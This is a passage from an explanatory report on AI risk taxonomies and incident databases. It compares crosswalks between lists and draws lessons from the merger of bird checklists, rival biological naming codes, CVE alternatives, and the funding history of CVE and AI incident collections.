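| Eticas taxonomy | The company's auditors review the matches by hand | Whether outsiders would choose the same matches |
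| Risk Atlas Nexus | Users gave informal feedback, which was positive | How many links are wrong |
| Dhiman's unified taxonomy | Dhiman worked through two examples, a medical system and a credit-scoring system | Whether it works inside a real organisation |
| AIRO and VAIR | Software tested syntax and logic; a W3C community group debated the concepts before adopting them | Whether they suit a wide range of real systems |

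AIRO and VAIR have had the most outside scrutiny. The W3C group had to agree to each concept before adding it to its Data Privacy Vocabulary. Golpayegani and colleagues also reviewed how other researchers had used their work, and found that 22 of the 63 studies that cited AIRO reused it. IBM built part of Risk Atlas Nexus on it. Reuse shows that people find the structure convenient, but it is weaker evidence than a test of whether they fill it in consistently. Only two of the studies in the review evaluated any part of the work.

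Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their matches tentative, and some do look doubtful. They list "PII leakage", the leaking of personal information, as an exact match for both MIT's privacy subdomain and "Prevent PII leakage", a control in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. But MIT's subdomain also includes AI that correctly infers private facts nobody disclosed. The match with the control also seems to conflict with their statement in the same paper that Eticas avoids equating a risk with a process control, because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing.

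The mistake would spread because programs can chain exact matches. Any SKOS program that reads the two links will treat MIT's subdomain as an exact match for the AIUC-1 control. A company could then believe that a safeguard against leaks also protects people from an AI system that guesses their medical conditions from their shopping.

None of the checks in the table measures how often a match is wrong. One way to measure this would be to have people classify the same incidents under both taxonomies. Suppose they put 50 incidents in category A of one taxonomy and 150 in category B of the other, with 45 in both. Then 90% of A falls within B (45 / 50), but only 30% of B falls within A (45 / 150). B is much broader, and anyone who had called the two an exact match would have to correct the table. The AI Incident Database is a good place to try this because it already hosts several taxonomies.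 The result would be reliable only if annotators agreed reasonably well within each taxonomy, and it would not cover risks that have not yet caused an incident.

### When the hub becomes another taxonomy

Many people who try to connect the existing taxonomies add another one. MIT's team combined the lists it found into a common frame of reference, which Risk Atlas Nexus now includes as one of its nine taxonomies. Eticas criticises the fragmentation among at least 74 taxonomies in a paper that then presents its own, which IBM has also added to Nexus. In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris compares four frameworks from ISO, NIST and China and proposes a fifth, "harmonised" framework.

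A hub taxonomy does no harm if people use it only to translate between other taxonomies, but a good one is tempting to use directly. Credo AI and the AI Incident Database already use MIT's categories directly, which gives MIT's team a reason to avoid changing them, even when a change would improve translation.

West and colleagues use an existing list, NIST's four functions, as the hub, which avoids creating another list. But the other frameworks then appear only in NIST's terms, and anything NIST's framework doesn't cover is easy to miss.

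A hub of incident numbers would avoid both problems, because databases can classify the Schwartz affair differently and still list it under the same number.

### When one side changes

A crosswalk between two taxonomies can become wrong when one of them is renumbered. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's account of the new edition, reports that OWASP moved "Misinformation" from ninth place to seventh. A table that matches NIST's "Confabulation" with "LLM09" without giving the year now points to the wrong risk. Changing the label to "LLM07" without the year would be ambiguous, because "LLM07" meant "System Prompt Leakage" in 2025.

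The 2026 entry also puts more emphasis on wrong answers that lead to wrong actions. In an example from Invicti, an AI assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. "Confabulation" is probably still a close match, but someone has to reread both definitions to confirm that.

NIST's crosswalks can take years to update. In January 2023 NIST mapped its framework to the final draft of an ISO standard on AI risk management, and a revised crosswalk followed in August 2025. Another crosswalk from January 2023 covers the "Proposed EU AI Act". The Act became law in 2024, after seven versions of the text, but NIST still lists the crosswalk without marking it as superseded.

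Mappers can reduce the problem by naming the exact versions they compared. OWASP's 2026 edition does this in a single appendix, which maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks and replaces the separate links in each 2025 entry. OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, so any errors in the appendix will have reached many readers. Naming the versions keeps a crosswalk accurate as a record of those versions, but readers still have to check whether the matches hold for the current edition.

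Permanent identifiers can hide a change in a category's meaning. Eticas has broadened "PII leakage" to include confidential business information and renamed it "sensitive-information-leakage". The old identifier redirects to the new entry, so links keep working. But the category now includes trade secrets, so it no longer exactly matches a control on personal information, and a program that follows the redirect won't detect the difference. Eticas records which version of its taxonomy each audit used, so later readers can look up the old meaning. It is also considering partly automated reviews of its matches.

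A hub makes most updates less work. When one of 74 taxonomies changes, its maintainers revise one table instead of 73, though a change to the hub itself requires a review of all 74 tables. The hub's maintainers should therefore change it rarely and announce changes well in advance, which is difficult in a field where new kinds of AI system appear every year.

### When a match hides a disagreement

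Two documents can define the same word differently. Leone de Castris points out that ISO's AI standards define risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. If some users became addicted to a profitable chatbot, the company could record the chatbot's popularity as a positive risk under ISO's definition, but the relevant risk under the Act's definition would be the harm to users. A crosswalk that matched the two terms because they are both called "risk" would hide this difference.

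Dhiman argues that many crosswalks between governance frameworks are misleading for similar reasons. The AI Act is a binding law about particular systems, NIST's framework is voluntary guidance about managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard organisations can be certified against. An ISO certificate covers how a company manages AI, but the Act also requires specific systems to meet specific conditions. A certified company that sees its controls lined up with articles of the Act might therefore assume that it complies when it doesn't.

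Dhiman proposes using the same evidence for each framework but reaching a separate conclusion under each. For a credit-scoring system, a company could use one set of test results and records for all three frameworks. The Act would still classify the system as high-risk because its list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, even if the company's own measurements under NIST's framework showed little risk. This is sensible, though the company still needs someone who understands each framework.

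Galdon Clavell and colleagues prefer to leave a gap when there is no good match. They found that their taxonomy directly covers seven of NIST's twelve generative AI risks and partly covers four. It doesn't cover the twelfth, intellectual property, so they tell users to consult another framework for it. Leaving a gap is more useful than listing a weak match because readers then know to look elsewhere.

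They also argue that the field needs several taxonomies, since researchers, developers, policymakers and auditors organise risks for different purposes. They disclose that their company sells audits based on one of those taxonomies. The argument is persuasive for the arrangement of categories, which CWE already varies for different readers, but weaker for definitions. An auditor and a developer may want "confabulation" listed under different categories, but neither benefits if the word covers an overlong summary in one list and only false statements in another.

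## Merging rival lists, and what happens when they split

Crosswalks let rival lists continue side by side, but they don't provide a total count of incidents. In September 2024 AIID held 759 incidents and AIAAIC's repository held 1,009. If neither list contained duplicates, together they covered between 1,009 and 1,768 different incidents. A single list would give one figure, and with a single legal definition a company could report an event once instead of working out which authorities would count it.

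Biologists mostly favour having one list. In the survey behind *Widespread support for a global species list with a formal governance system*, 77% of respondents thought a unified list of all life forms would be a net benefit. Even among taxonomists, whose judgements such a list might override, support was 73%. Nearly half the respondents had run into problems with competing lists.

The case for several lists is that people need categories for different purposes. An engineer wants to know which part of a system failed, while an insurer wants to know what the failure cost and who has to pay. Separate lists also preserve minority opinions that a single committee would outvote, and they give users an alternative if one list closes. AIID's editors partly avoid choosing between one list and several by keeping one set of incident numbers and several taxonomies.

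### Which parts have to agree

Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions "must ultimately be reconciled", because a definition determines what people are obliged to do. They think taxonomies can coexist, since each describes a different aspect of an incident. They are less certain about definitions elsewhere in the paper, where the first open problem they list includes whether to standardise definitions at all.

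Their argument about definitions is convincing for laws. A company subject to two laws has to satisfy both, and New York's legislators made that easier by adopting California's wording. But nobody is required to report anything to AIID or the OECD, so the difference between their definitions doesn't make compliance harder for companies. It only prevents researchers from comparing the totals directly.

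The argument about taxonomies has an exception too, because a taxonomy becomes hard to change once a law depends on it. CITES, the treaty that restricts trade in endangered wildlife, needs standard species lists so customs officers know which animals it covers. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) needs them for its Red List, which rates each species' risk of extinction. Garnett, Johnston and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List* that 68 of the 82 IUCN expert groups concerned with CITES species did not use the treaty's lists. A country that follows both has to reconcile the two taxonomies in its own legislation.

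CITES changes its lists slowly, after three to ten years of review, because its member countries must approve each change and some have political reasons to avoid changes. Another treaty, the Convention on Migratory Species, took three meetings over ten years to replace an old bird list. Garnett, who was there, recalls that the proposal was about to fail when a key delegate spoke up for it.

The wording matters if anyone's duties depend on it, which can be true of a category as well as a definition. For example, the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, and companies whose systems fall under that list have extra obligations. If another country adopted a slightly different list, companies would face the same difficulty as with two definitions of an incident.

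### How the bird lists merged

Ornithologists recently merged most of their global bird lists into one, AviList. A decade ago they had four. The IOC World Bird List, the eBird/Clements Checklist and BirdLife International's checklist each had a new version at least once a year, while the Howard & Moore Checklist appeared less often. According to AviList's launch statement, the committees behind the first three often considered different questions in a given year and could overlook an important publication for years. Even when they considered the same evidence at the same time, they sometimes reached different conclusions.

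More research would not have removed all the differences, so someone had to decide how to resolve those that remained. Conix, Cuypers and Pence (2024), in *Measuring and explaining disagreement in bird taxonomy*, found that ornithologists disagreed more about rank, such as whether a bird is a species or a subspecies, when the birds were less studied. Disagreements about where one group ends and the next begins showed no such pattern.

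The maintainers of the bird lists began talking in 2016. In 2017 they tested a procedure on one family (ducks, geese and swans), reviewing only the points where the lists disagreed. At a congress in Vancouver in 2018, they agreed to form a working group under the International Ornithologists' Union, which had no list of its own to defend. The Union's *Working Group Avian Checklists* (2026) names nine members of the group's taxonomic committee. Frank Rheindt, who is also a member of the commission responsible for the zoological code, chaired the committee. The other members included people from the three frequently updated lists and from the committees that classify the birds of North and South America.

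The committee worked through the differences in batches:

1. A technical team compared particular editions of the three global lists and picked out every species, genus or family on which they differed.
2. The committee posted each case on GitHub, a website for managing software projects, and discussed it there.
3. Members voted, and the majority decided.
4. The committee wrote a short explanation of each decision, including the alternatives it had considered, to publish with the list.

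A separate group of specialists voted on disputes over the spelling and use of scientific names. There were far fewer of these.

The committee began voting on species in February 2021, making about 15 decisions a month at first and about 33 later. It finished in July 2024 and published the first version of AviList, which recognises 11,131 species, on 11 June 2025. Rheindt, Donald and colleagues (2025) report in *AviList* that the work resolved more than 1,000 disagreements at species level.

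Members could see one another's votes, but the public can't yet. AviList says it intends to publish the discussions once it has dealt with copyright problems. Until then, it says it will send an anonymised version of a case to anyone who asks, so outsiders can find out why the committee made a decision but not who voted for it.

### What the bird lists' users gave up

The number of species that changed status depends on which list a person used before. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which runs the sightings database eBird, aligned its list with AviList over several years. eBird (2024) gained 141 species from splits and lost 16 to mergers, which birders call "lumps". eBird (2025) gained another 40 and lost 18. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with AviList. Shortly before AviList's release, James, a contributor to the website BirdForum, used a predicted list of changes to calculate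 that the IOC list would instead lose 141 species to lumps and gain only 18 from splits.

The committee merged the redpolls, small finches that some lists had divided into three species, into one species and split the island thrush into 16. Such changes could matter a lot to a birder who keeps a lifetime tally.

Birda, an app for recording sightings, removed the setting that let users choose between the IOC, Clements and BirdLife taxonomies. BUBO, a website where birders keep their tallies, moved everyone's IOC lists to AviList.

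The lists' maintainers gave up more than their users did. The IOC and Clements teams had each spent years building a following, but they agreed to stop making their own taxonomic decisions. BirdLife is also moving to AviList, though the AviList team expects this to take up to five years. BirdLife's list underlies the IUCN Red List, so when a species is split, someone has to work out the population and extinction risk of each new species.

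AviList gained users quickly. Less than a month after the launch, the British Ornithologists' Union announced that it would adopt the new list (BOU, 2025). The union had chosen the IOC list in 2018 largely because the IOC and Clements teams were already starting to cooperate.

The committee limited its scope to keep the job manageable. According to AviList, the three lists differed on too many subspecies to reconcile in the time available, so the first version mostly copied the IOC's subspecies list. The committee also didn't try to impose a single English name on each bird. The International Ornithologists' Union had already said that no country should have to give up a long-established local name. The North American committee, which dates from 1883, advises AviList but isn't bound by its decisions, so their lists can still differ.

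The Trust for Avian Systematics, the charity that owns the Howard & Moore Checklist, refused to join. It gives its side in *Introduction to online material for the evolving H&M Checklist*. Les Christidis, whom the trust had chosen as editor, argued for a single list at the Vancouver congress without the trust's backing and resigned. He went on to chair AviList's executive committee. The trust says some people feared a single list would stifle alternative views. The trust prefers to wait for strong evidence before recognising new species, and it records significant minority opinions in footnotes.

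AviList's published explanations partly address this concern, because they describe the options the committee rejected. But a footnote in a list run by dissenters protects a minority better than a paragraph written by the majority. The refusal also has practical consequences. Ornithologists now have two global lists instead of four, and CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, still uses the smaller project's list, Howard & Moore, for its bird species.

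### Why biologists declined a single code

The BioCode was a proposal for one set of naming rules for all organisms. Biologists had five codes when McNeill made the case for it in *General Introduction to the Draft BioCode*. Hawksworth (2011), in *Introducing the Draft BioCode (2011)*, traces the idea to a 1985 symposium in Brighton. An international committee wrote a first draft in 1995 and revised it in 1997. The BioCode would have governed only new names, leaving old ones under the existing codes. No governing body adopted it. A new draft in 2011 was more modest. Hawksworth described it as a framework over the existing codes, and the body responsible for each group of organisms could adopt it when ready, but none did.

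Many of the people who would have had to apply the BioCode saw no need for it. Brummitt (1997) titled a paper *The BioCode is unnecessary and unwanted*. Botanists rarely have to name animals, so most would have had to learn new rules to solve a problem they didn't have. Botanists also complained that the organisers had hardly consulted ordinary taxonomists.

*A zoologist's viewpoint on the Draft BioCode* (Dubois, 2011) gives the fullest objections to the draft. Dubois supported the aim of a precise and simple system but thought it was too late, because the codes had developed separately for so long that applying one set of rules to plants and animals would change many existing names. Dubois also thought the draft favoured botanical rules where the zoological ones were better. If neither set of rules was better, Dubois wanted the botanists to change, because zoologists had named about two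 million groups and botanists only some hundreds of thousands.

The objection about existing names is weaker if the BioCode applies only to new ones. But that would hardly have made things simpler, because biologists would have had to learn an extra code while still using the old codes for every name already in print.

Dubois did want the codes to share a terminology. A zoologist calls a name "available" if its author published it properly, and "valid" if it is the right name to use. A botanist calls the first kind "validly published" and the second "correct". Zoologists also use "correct", but for spelling. Dubois, who taught both subjects, reports that students found this impossible to understand. He suggests that the mismatch had lasted because so few biologists practised both kinds of taxonomy.

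"Valid" has had two incompatible meanings in neighbouring sciences for generations, with little damage because few people need both. This suggests that conflicting definitions don't always have to be reconciled. But one AI company may have to apply the definitions of California, New York and the EU to the same event on the same day.

Biologists eventually accepted one part of the plan separately. The International Association for Plant Taxonomy ran a trial register of new plant names and entered almost 10,000 in 19 months. Its notice *Registration of plant names* (1999) reports no serious technical problems, but that year's botanical congress refused to make registration compulsory and ended the trial. From 2013 the botanists' code required registration for fungi only, so the specialists who wanted the rule could have it without waiting for everyone else.

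### The SeqCode

Microbiologists split over what can serve as a type. The code for bacteria and archaea requires a living culture, with samples in collections in at least two countries. Most of these organisms have never grown in a laboratory, and researchers know them only from DNA in soil, seawater or the human gut. Some microbiologists proposed accepting a genome sequence instead, but the committee responsible for the code voted against it in 2020. Opponents argued that nobody can run new experiments on a sequence, and that a genome pieced together from a mixed sample may combine fragments of several organisms.

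The supporters launched their own code, the SeqCode, in 2022. It accepts genome sequences as types and has an online register, but its rules for forming names and deciding priority are close to those of the older code. It also recognises names valid under the older code, so microbiologists don't have to rename anything they've already cultured.

The older code does not recognize SeqCode names in return, so someone who later grows a microbe with a SeqCode name is allowed to give it another. How often this happens will depend on whether microbiologists keep the SeqCode name out of courtesy. The split has at least made the problem of naming uncultured microbes harder to ignore. In 2024 supporters of the older code proposed giving formal status to the provisional names researchers use for these microbes.

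The dispute was over which organisms could have a name, and a faster committee would not have settled it. Virologists avoided a similar split by accepting new species known only from a genetic sequence.

### Two attempts to replace CVE numbers

Distributed Weakness Filing, Kurt Seifried's rival numbering system, joined the CVE Program as an issuer in 2016. In 2021 Seifried and Josh Bressers, now at VulnCheck, relaunched the project outside the programme. Anyone could request a number through a web form and get one almost at once.

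At first the founders issued numbers that began with "CVE" and ended in a figure above one million, to avoid clashing with official ones. The CVE Program had not authorised these numbers and objected. A customer who saw one in a security notice could have searched the official list for it and found nothing. The founders changed the prefix, and the project became the Global Security Database, run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

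The database had a better procedure for quick requests but never replaced CVE, and the project faded. Security products and government buyers already relied on CVE numbers, so a company that adopted the new numbers would still have needed the old ones and would have gained little for the extra work. Meanwhile the CVE Program had adopted the founders' best idea by recruiting more issuers, which dealt with much of the original complaint.

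### Europe's database and GCVE

Two European projects started in 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD) in May. A law passed in 2022 had required it to build one, so the plan came before that spring's scare over CVE's funding. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre announced GCVE in April, the decentralised numbering system whose design ETSI borrowed for its directory of AI incident collections.

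The EUVD gives each entry its own number and shows the CVE number beside it, so a security team can search with the number it already has. The EUVD adds advice from European response teams. ENISA also issues CVE numbers.

GCVE gives issuers more independence, because each can assign identifiers without asking a central office. Each issuer has a number that forms part of every identifier it assigns. Issuer number zero stands for the CVE Program, so every CVE number already has a GCVE equivalent. The phf flaw, CVE-1999-0067, becomes GCVE-0-1999-0067. An issuer can also number a flaw that has no CVE number, under its own policy on what counts as a vulnerability. Two issuers could number the same flaw, and someone would then have to link the entries.

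The people who run the existing system say Europe isn't competing with it. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who leads ENISA's work on vulnerabilities, told a conference in August 2026 that the agency didn't see the EUVD as duplicating effort, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Carvalho also doubted that another model would emerge. Elizabeth Eigner of Microsoft said there was no risk of two different systems "as it stands now."

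Eigner's colleague Lisa Olson was less sure. She said most regulators still wanted CVE to be the standard, but that the programme had to "really rise to the moment" or a competitor could replace it.

Carvalho and Eigner are right about the EUVD as it works today, because most of its value would disappear without CVE numbers. GCVE builds on CVE by reusing its numbers, but also competes with it, because GCVE's issuers can create new numbers without the CVE Program's permission. They could carry on if CVE became very slow or closed. A rising share of new entries without CVE numbers in either European system would mean that security teams had begun to need two sets of numbers.

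### When rivals merge, coexist or fade

The table gives the most likely reason for each outcome, inferred from six cases. All six are in biology or software security, and two are less than two years old.

| Rivals | Outcome | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Global bird lists | Three are merging; one stayed out | They classified the same birds, duplicated one another's work and shared the votes |
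| BioCode and the existing codes | Nobody adopted the BioCode | Few biologists needed more than one code |
| SeqCode and the bacterial code | Both continue, with some overlap | The older code excluded most microbes |
| Distributed Weakness Filing, later the Global Security Database, and CVE | The rival faded | Buyers already required CVE numbers, and CVE recruited more issuers |
| EUVD and CVE | Both continue | The EUVD reuses CVE numbers |
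| GCVE and CVE | Both continue so far | GCVE includes the old numbers but can issue new ones |

Among AI lists, the incident collections are most like the bird lists. AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor often describe the same events from the same news reports, so their keepers duplicate a lot of work. But none of them has offered to stop publishing separately, and AIAAIC would have something to lose because it reserves part of its data for paying members. The incident collections also have no equivalent of Avibase, the database AviList's technical team built on, which already recorded how species corresponded across the bird lists.

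The maintainers of the three collections could start with a trial like the one on ducks. They might match their entries on invented court citations and discuss only the cases that one collection lists as a single incident and another lists as several. This would take weeks rather than years and would show whether they can agree on what counts as one incident. They could leave the categories alone, as the ornithologists did with subspecies.

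Merging the risk lists is much less likely to work. The bird committee's members were voting on the same animals, and they could examine skins, recordings and genomes. Two risk lists may not even describe the same things, and the result of a majority vote on whether "overreliance" belongs under "misinformation" would depend mostly on who was on the committee. There is also less to gain, since few duties depend on these lists.

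Conditions for merging legal definitions are better than they were for the BioCode. Companies work under several AI laws at once, and because the definitions are only a few years old, few records would need changing. Dubois complained that the biologists began too late, which is a reason for legislators to start now.

A new AI list might start for the same reason the SeqCode did. OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks from CVE numbering, much as the bacterial code excluded uncultured microbes. If other developers do the same, researchers who find jailbreaks will have a good reason to set up their own register. That register would do little harm if its founders recognised existing names, as the SeqCode does, and cited a CVE number wherever a flaw already had one.

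No large buyer or regulator yet requires numbers from a particular AI incident list, so no list has the advantage that protected CVE from its rivals. The first list to be required could become very hard to replace, even if a better one appeared later. A regulator that wants to keep the choice open could ask for "an identifier from a public incident list" and accept identifiers from several lists. Anyone starting a new list can help by recording AIID's number for every incident that already has one.

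## Paying for the work

CVE outlasted its rivals because buyers of security products required its numbers, but the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid for the programme through contracts with MITRE. In April 2025 the programme came within a day of losing its funding. The maintainers of AI lists spend far less, but most of them also depend on one or two sources of income.

### Thirty contract changes in seven years

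The US House Energy and Commerce Committee began investigating CVE in March 2017, after press reports of the backlog. It found that DHS had awarded or modified the contract 30 times in nearly seven years, that the funding had varied sharply, and that neither DHS nor MITRE had done much to oversee the programme (*Cybersecurity Strategy Report*, 2018).

Defense Daily reports the funding figures from letters that the committee's leaders sent to both organisations in August 2018. CVE received $6.7 million in 2012 and $1.7 million in 2015, an average fall of 37% a year. Its funding rose to about $4 million in 2016.

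These cuts may help explain the backlog, but money wasn't the only constraint. Output barely rose in 2016, when funding more than doubled, and recovered only in 2017, once many more organisations could issue numbers.

The committee's leaders wanted DHS to give CVE its own line in the department's annual budget. This was meant to make funding predictable and, according to HSToday, to be cost-neutral. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Want the Cyber Vulnerabilities Register Improved* (2018) reports their argument that a dedicated source would free the programme from "short-term projects" designed to fit within a single contract. They also asked DHS and MITRE to review the programme every two years. CyberScoop's *House panel rips CVE contracting and oversight policies* reports that they blamed the lack of regular reviews for allowing small problems "to fester".

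Two years later it was still hard for an outsider to find out what CVE cost. In November 2020 the vulnerability researcher Brian Martin asked DHS how much it had given MITRE for CVE in 2019. In the correspondence, published as Martin's *DHS* (2020), DHS asked for more information. Martin supplied a contract number from a document on the department's website, and DHS replied that a search for it had found nothing.

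### April 2025

On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE Board that the contract for CVE "and several other related programs" would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that the contract listed on the government's spending website was worth about $40 million the previous year. That is ten times the 2016 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the later contract probably also paid for other programmes.

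CISA, the programme's sponsor within DHS, extended the contract that night by using an option already in it. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* put the extension at 11 months, which moved the next deadline to March 2026.

CISA later denied that money had been the problem. Matt Hartman, then acting head of its cybersecurity division, called it "a contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved before the contract lapsed. That may be accurate, but a late signature would have stopped the work just as a budget cut would. Several people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been left unsettled until the last minute.

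MITRE was also losing other government work. Virginia Business reported that MITRE planned to lay off 442 people in Virginia by early June, after the government said it was cancelling more than $28 million in MITRE contracts. Even a short gap in CVE's funding could therefore have done lasting damage if experienced staff had found other jobs before the money returned.

### What would have stopped, and what would have survived

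MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the CVE website would stay up after the contract expired but would get no new records. Existing numbers would have kept their meaning, and security companies already had their own copies of the list. A company could still have looked up older flaws, such as the phf flaw from the 1990s.

At the 2025 rate of roughly 130 new records a day, a month's gap would have left nearly 4,000 flaws without a public record. Issuers that had already reserved numbers could have kept using them in their own security notices for a while, and VulnCheck reserved blocks for this purpose. But nobody would have been adding those notices to the common list, so customers would have had to watch each issuer's website.

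NIST's National Vulnerability Database would have stayed open, and its analysts could have kept working through their backlog, but they would have had no new CVE records to copy.

CWE, MITRE's list of weakness types, was at risk too. MITRE said on 16 April that it had found money to keep "the programs" running, and named both CVE and CWE. A lapse would have harmed CWE more slowly than CVE, because types of flaw change much less often than individual flaws. Analysts could have kept using CWE-89, the number for SQL injection, for years, but nobody at MITRE would have been correcting entries or adding types for new technology.

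An AI vocabulary would fail in the same uneven way. Without staff, its definitions and categories might stay usable for a year or two, but its incident records would start to go out of date within days. A steward short of money should therefore fund the intake of new incidents first and postpone the next taxonomy revision.

### The CVE Foundation

On 16 April, as news of the extension was still emerging, members of the CVE Board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. Its founding statement, quoted by Virginia Business, describes "a coalition of longtime, active CVE Board members", though early reports attributed the Foundation to the whole Board. The members had been planning it for a year, so the crisis mainly affected when they announced it.

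The founders objected to a worldwide resource "being tied to a single government sponsor". The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement from a group of technology companies, also notes that the programme relies heavily on US money and oversight. CISA took the opposite view, arguing that it should keep the programme because "privatization, or industry capture" would erode trust in it.

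Each side had identified a real weakness in the other's plan. A single government can withdraw its money or sign the contract too late. A foundation with many donors doesn't depend on one funder, but the companies most able to donate also make the products whose vulnerabilities CVE lists. The commentary site Energy Central reported in 2025 that the Foundation's executive director was Lisa Olson of Microsoft and that its board also included people from the software company Red Hat and NIST. All were experienced, long-standing members of the CVE Board, but a foundation funded by their employers would have needed strict rules on conflicts of interest.

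A reader commenting on KrebsOnSecurity's article suggested charging companies for each CVE number they create. The idea is appealing because the companies whose products have the most flaws would pay the most, but it would also reward companies for hiding flaws. The Linux kernel's developers, who assign a number to almost any fix that might affect security, would owe far more than a company that avoided issuing numbers whenever it could.

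### The contract of 2026

In August 2025 two CISA officials publicly promised to support the programme, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials commit to supporting top vulnerability cataloging program* (2025). The CVE Board heard on 21 January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that plans extended well beyond that month.

CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a CVE Board member and co-founder of the Foundation, said the programme used to compete with other projects for leftover money. Allor understood that CISA would now fund it before allocating the leftover money.

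If that is right, CVE got roughly what the House committee's leaders had recommended about seven and a half years earlier. But the evidence is second-hand. Neither CISA nor MITRE has published the sum, and even the Board hasn't seen the contract. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told CSO Online that the programme was "fully funded" but didn't confirm the budget line. A protected line would keep CVE's money from going to other CISA projects, but it wouldn't protect CVE from a cut to the whole agency.

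The Foundation began to reconsider its plans. Allor asked, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" The threat of a rival may have helped improve CVE's position, although CISA had its own reasons to avoid a second embarrassment.

Supporters in Congress have tried to make the arrangement more permanent. In *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defence policy bill. Such a law would make it harder for CISA to drop CVE, but it wouldn't itself supply any money, because Congress votes on spending separately. By August, officials were warning against rules that would make the programme less adaptable, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

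### How the zoologists' commission nearly ran out of money

The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature costs far less to run than CVE but still came close to insolvency. Although its commissioners are unpaid, it needs a small secretariat to handle applications, publish rulings and answer questions. A London charity, the International Trust for Zoological Nomenclature, paid for that office for decades, and in 2013 it warned that its money was about to run out.

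The National University of Singapore took in the secretariat, which moved from London to the university's natural history museum. This kept the commission working but left it dependent on the university's goodwill instead of a charity's savings.

Zoologists could have kept naming animals if the office had closed, because they don't need the commission's approval. The closure would have affected the hard cases that need a ruling. CVE is more vulnerable to such a closure because its issuers need a central service to get new numbers and publish records.

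The commission's trouble also shows that even a cheap, widely used vocabulary can be hard to fund. Every zoologist benefits from stable names, but each can use the code without paying, and no particular museum or university was responsible for keeping the office open. The people who maintain AI risk and incident lists have the same problem with companies that build products on their free data.

### How the AI lists pay their way

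The AI Incident Database (AIID) publishes the most about its finances, though it doesn't give a total budget. The database has always run on very little money, and its costs have begun to rise (McGregor, 2026, *Funding the AIID*). In November 2025, visitors transferred enough data to download the whole collection nearly 80,000 times. In December, traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free. McGregor suspects that some of these visitors were AI agents.

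AIID had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, but most don't pay. McGregor notes that a Google search for the database's web address returned a full page of ads from other companies. Those companies were paying Google to reach AIID's readers, and McGregor invites them to sponsor the database instead.

McGregor wants money for five kinds of work: adding and labelling incidents, hosting, solving methodological problems, maintaining the software, and new projects such as databases on particular types of incident. He hopes philanthropic foundations will help extend the database but doubts that their grants suit routine maintenance, and he asks to hear from anyone who disagrees. His doubt is reasonable, because a foundation has more to announce when it funds a new database than when it pays an editor to correct the date on an old record.

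His main hope is the governance, risk and compliance industry, which sells companies software and advice for managing AI. In January 2026 AIID's parent organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, announced a one-year trial with a limited number of independent sponsors, led by Trustible, an AI governance company. Sponsors get direct input into the database's development, early and guaranteed access to its data, and a chance to associate their brands with it.

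Compliance companies are safer sponsors than AI developers, who would be paying for a record of their own failures. But compliance products are easier to sell when AI looks dangerous, and sponsors with "direct input" could favour categories that match their software. AIID could reduce these risks by publishing each sponsor's payments and requests, and by keeping sponsors out of decisions about particular incidents. Early access is a smaller concern as long as the public version follows soon after with the same data.

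McGregor built AIID with help from the Partnership on AI, before he and others founded the Collaborative to maintain it. The database survived the move to a new organisation, which is encouraging for anyone who starts a list inside a larger one.

The MIT AI Risk Repository relies on its two host universities, so it can draw on academic staff and well-known names. But universities reward researchers more for new findings than for maintenance. During 2025, the time between the repository's updates grew from four months to eight. Limited staff time might explain this, or the team may have found fewer lists worth adding.

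The incident monitor is a small part of the work of the OECD, which governments finance. Member countries pay dues based mainly on the size of their economies, and can give extra money for projects they favour. This makes a sudden closure unlikely. However, the monitor must compete with work on tax, education and trade when members agree the OECD's programme, and a government that disliked the monitor's results could press for other work instead.

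### Subscriptions and the drug-reaction dictionary

Drug companies pay for the vocabulary they use to report side effects. The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) provides standard terms, so regulators can count "nausea" and "feeling sick" together. It belongs to the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and the drug industry agree on technical standards. A maintenance office reviews requests for new terms and publishes a new version twice a year.

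Companies pay for MedDRA through an annual subscription that rises with their revenue, while regulators, universities and other non-commercial users get it free. Subscriptions have kept the dictionary going since the late 1990s without a yearly appeal for donations. No single subscriber has much power over it, because losing one company's fee wouldn't threaten the budget.

Companies keep subscribing to MedDRA because regulators in major markets expect reports coded in it. No regulator yet requires a particular AI vocabulary, so a company asked to pay for one could switch to a free list. MedDRA's licence also bars subscribers from sharing it with anyone who doesn't have a licence. If the steward of an AI vocabulary copied this rule, journalists and victims would find it harder to check how a company had classified an incident. The steward could instead keep the vocabulary free and charge companies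 for services such as faster data feeds, training or guaranteed support.

| Source of money | Example | Stability | Independence | Free access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | CVE | Good between renewals; a missed renewal can stop everything | Exposed to one government's priorities | Yes |
| Membership dues | OECD monitor | High, while members value the work | Shared among governments, any of which may object | Yes |
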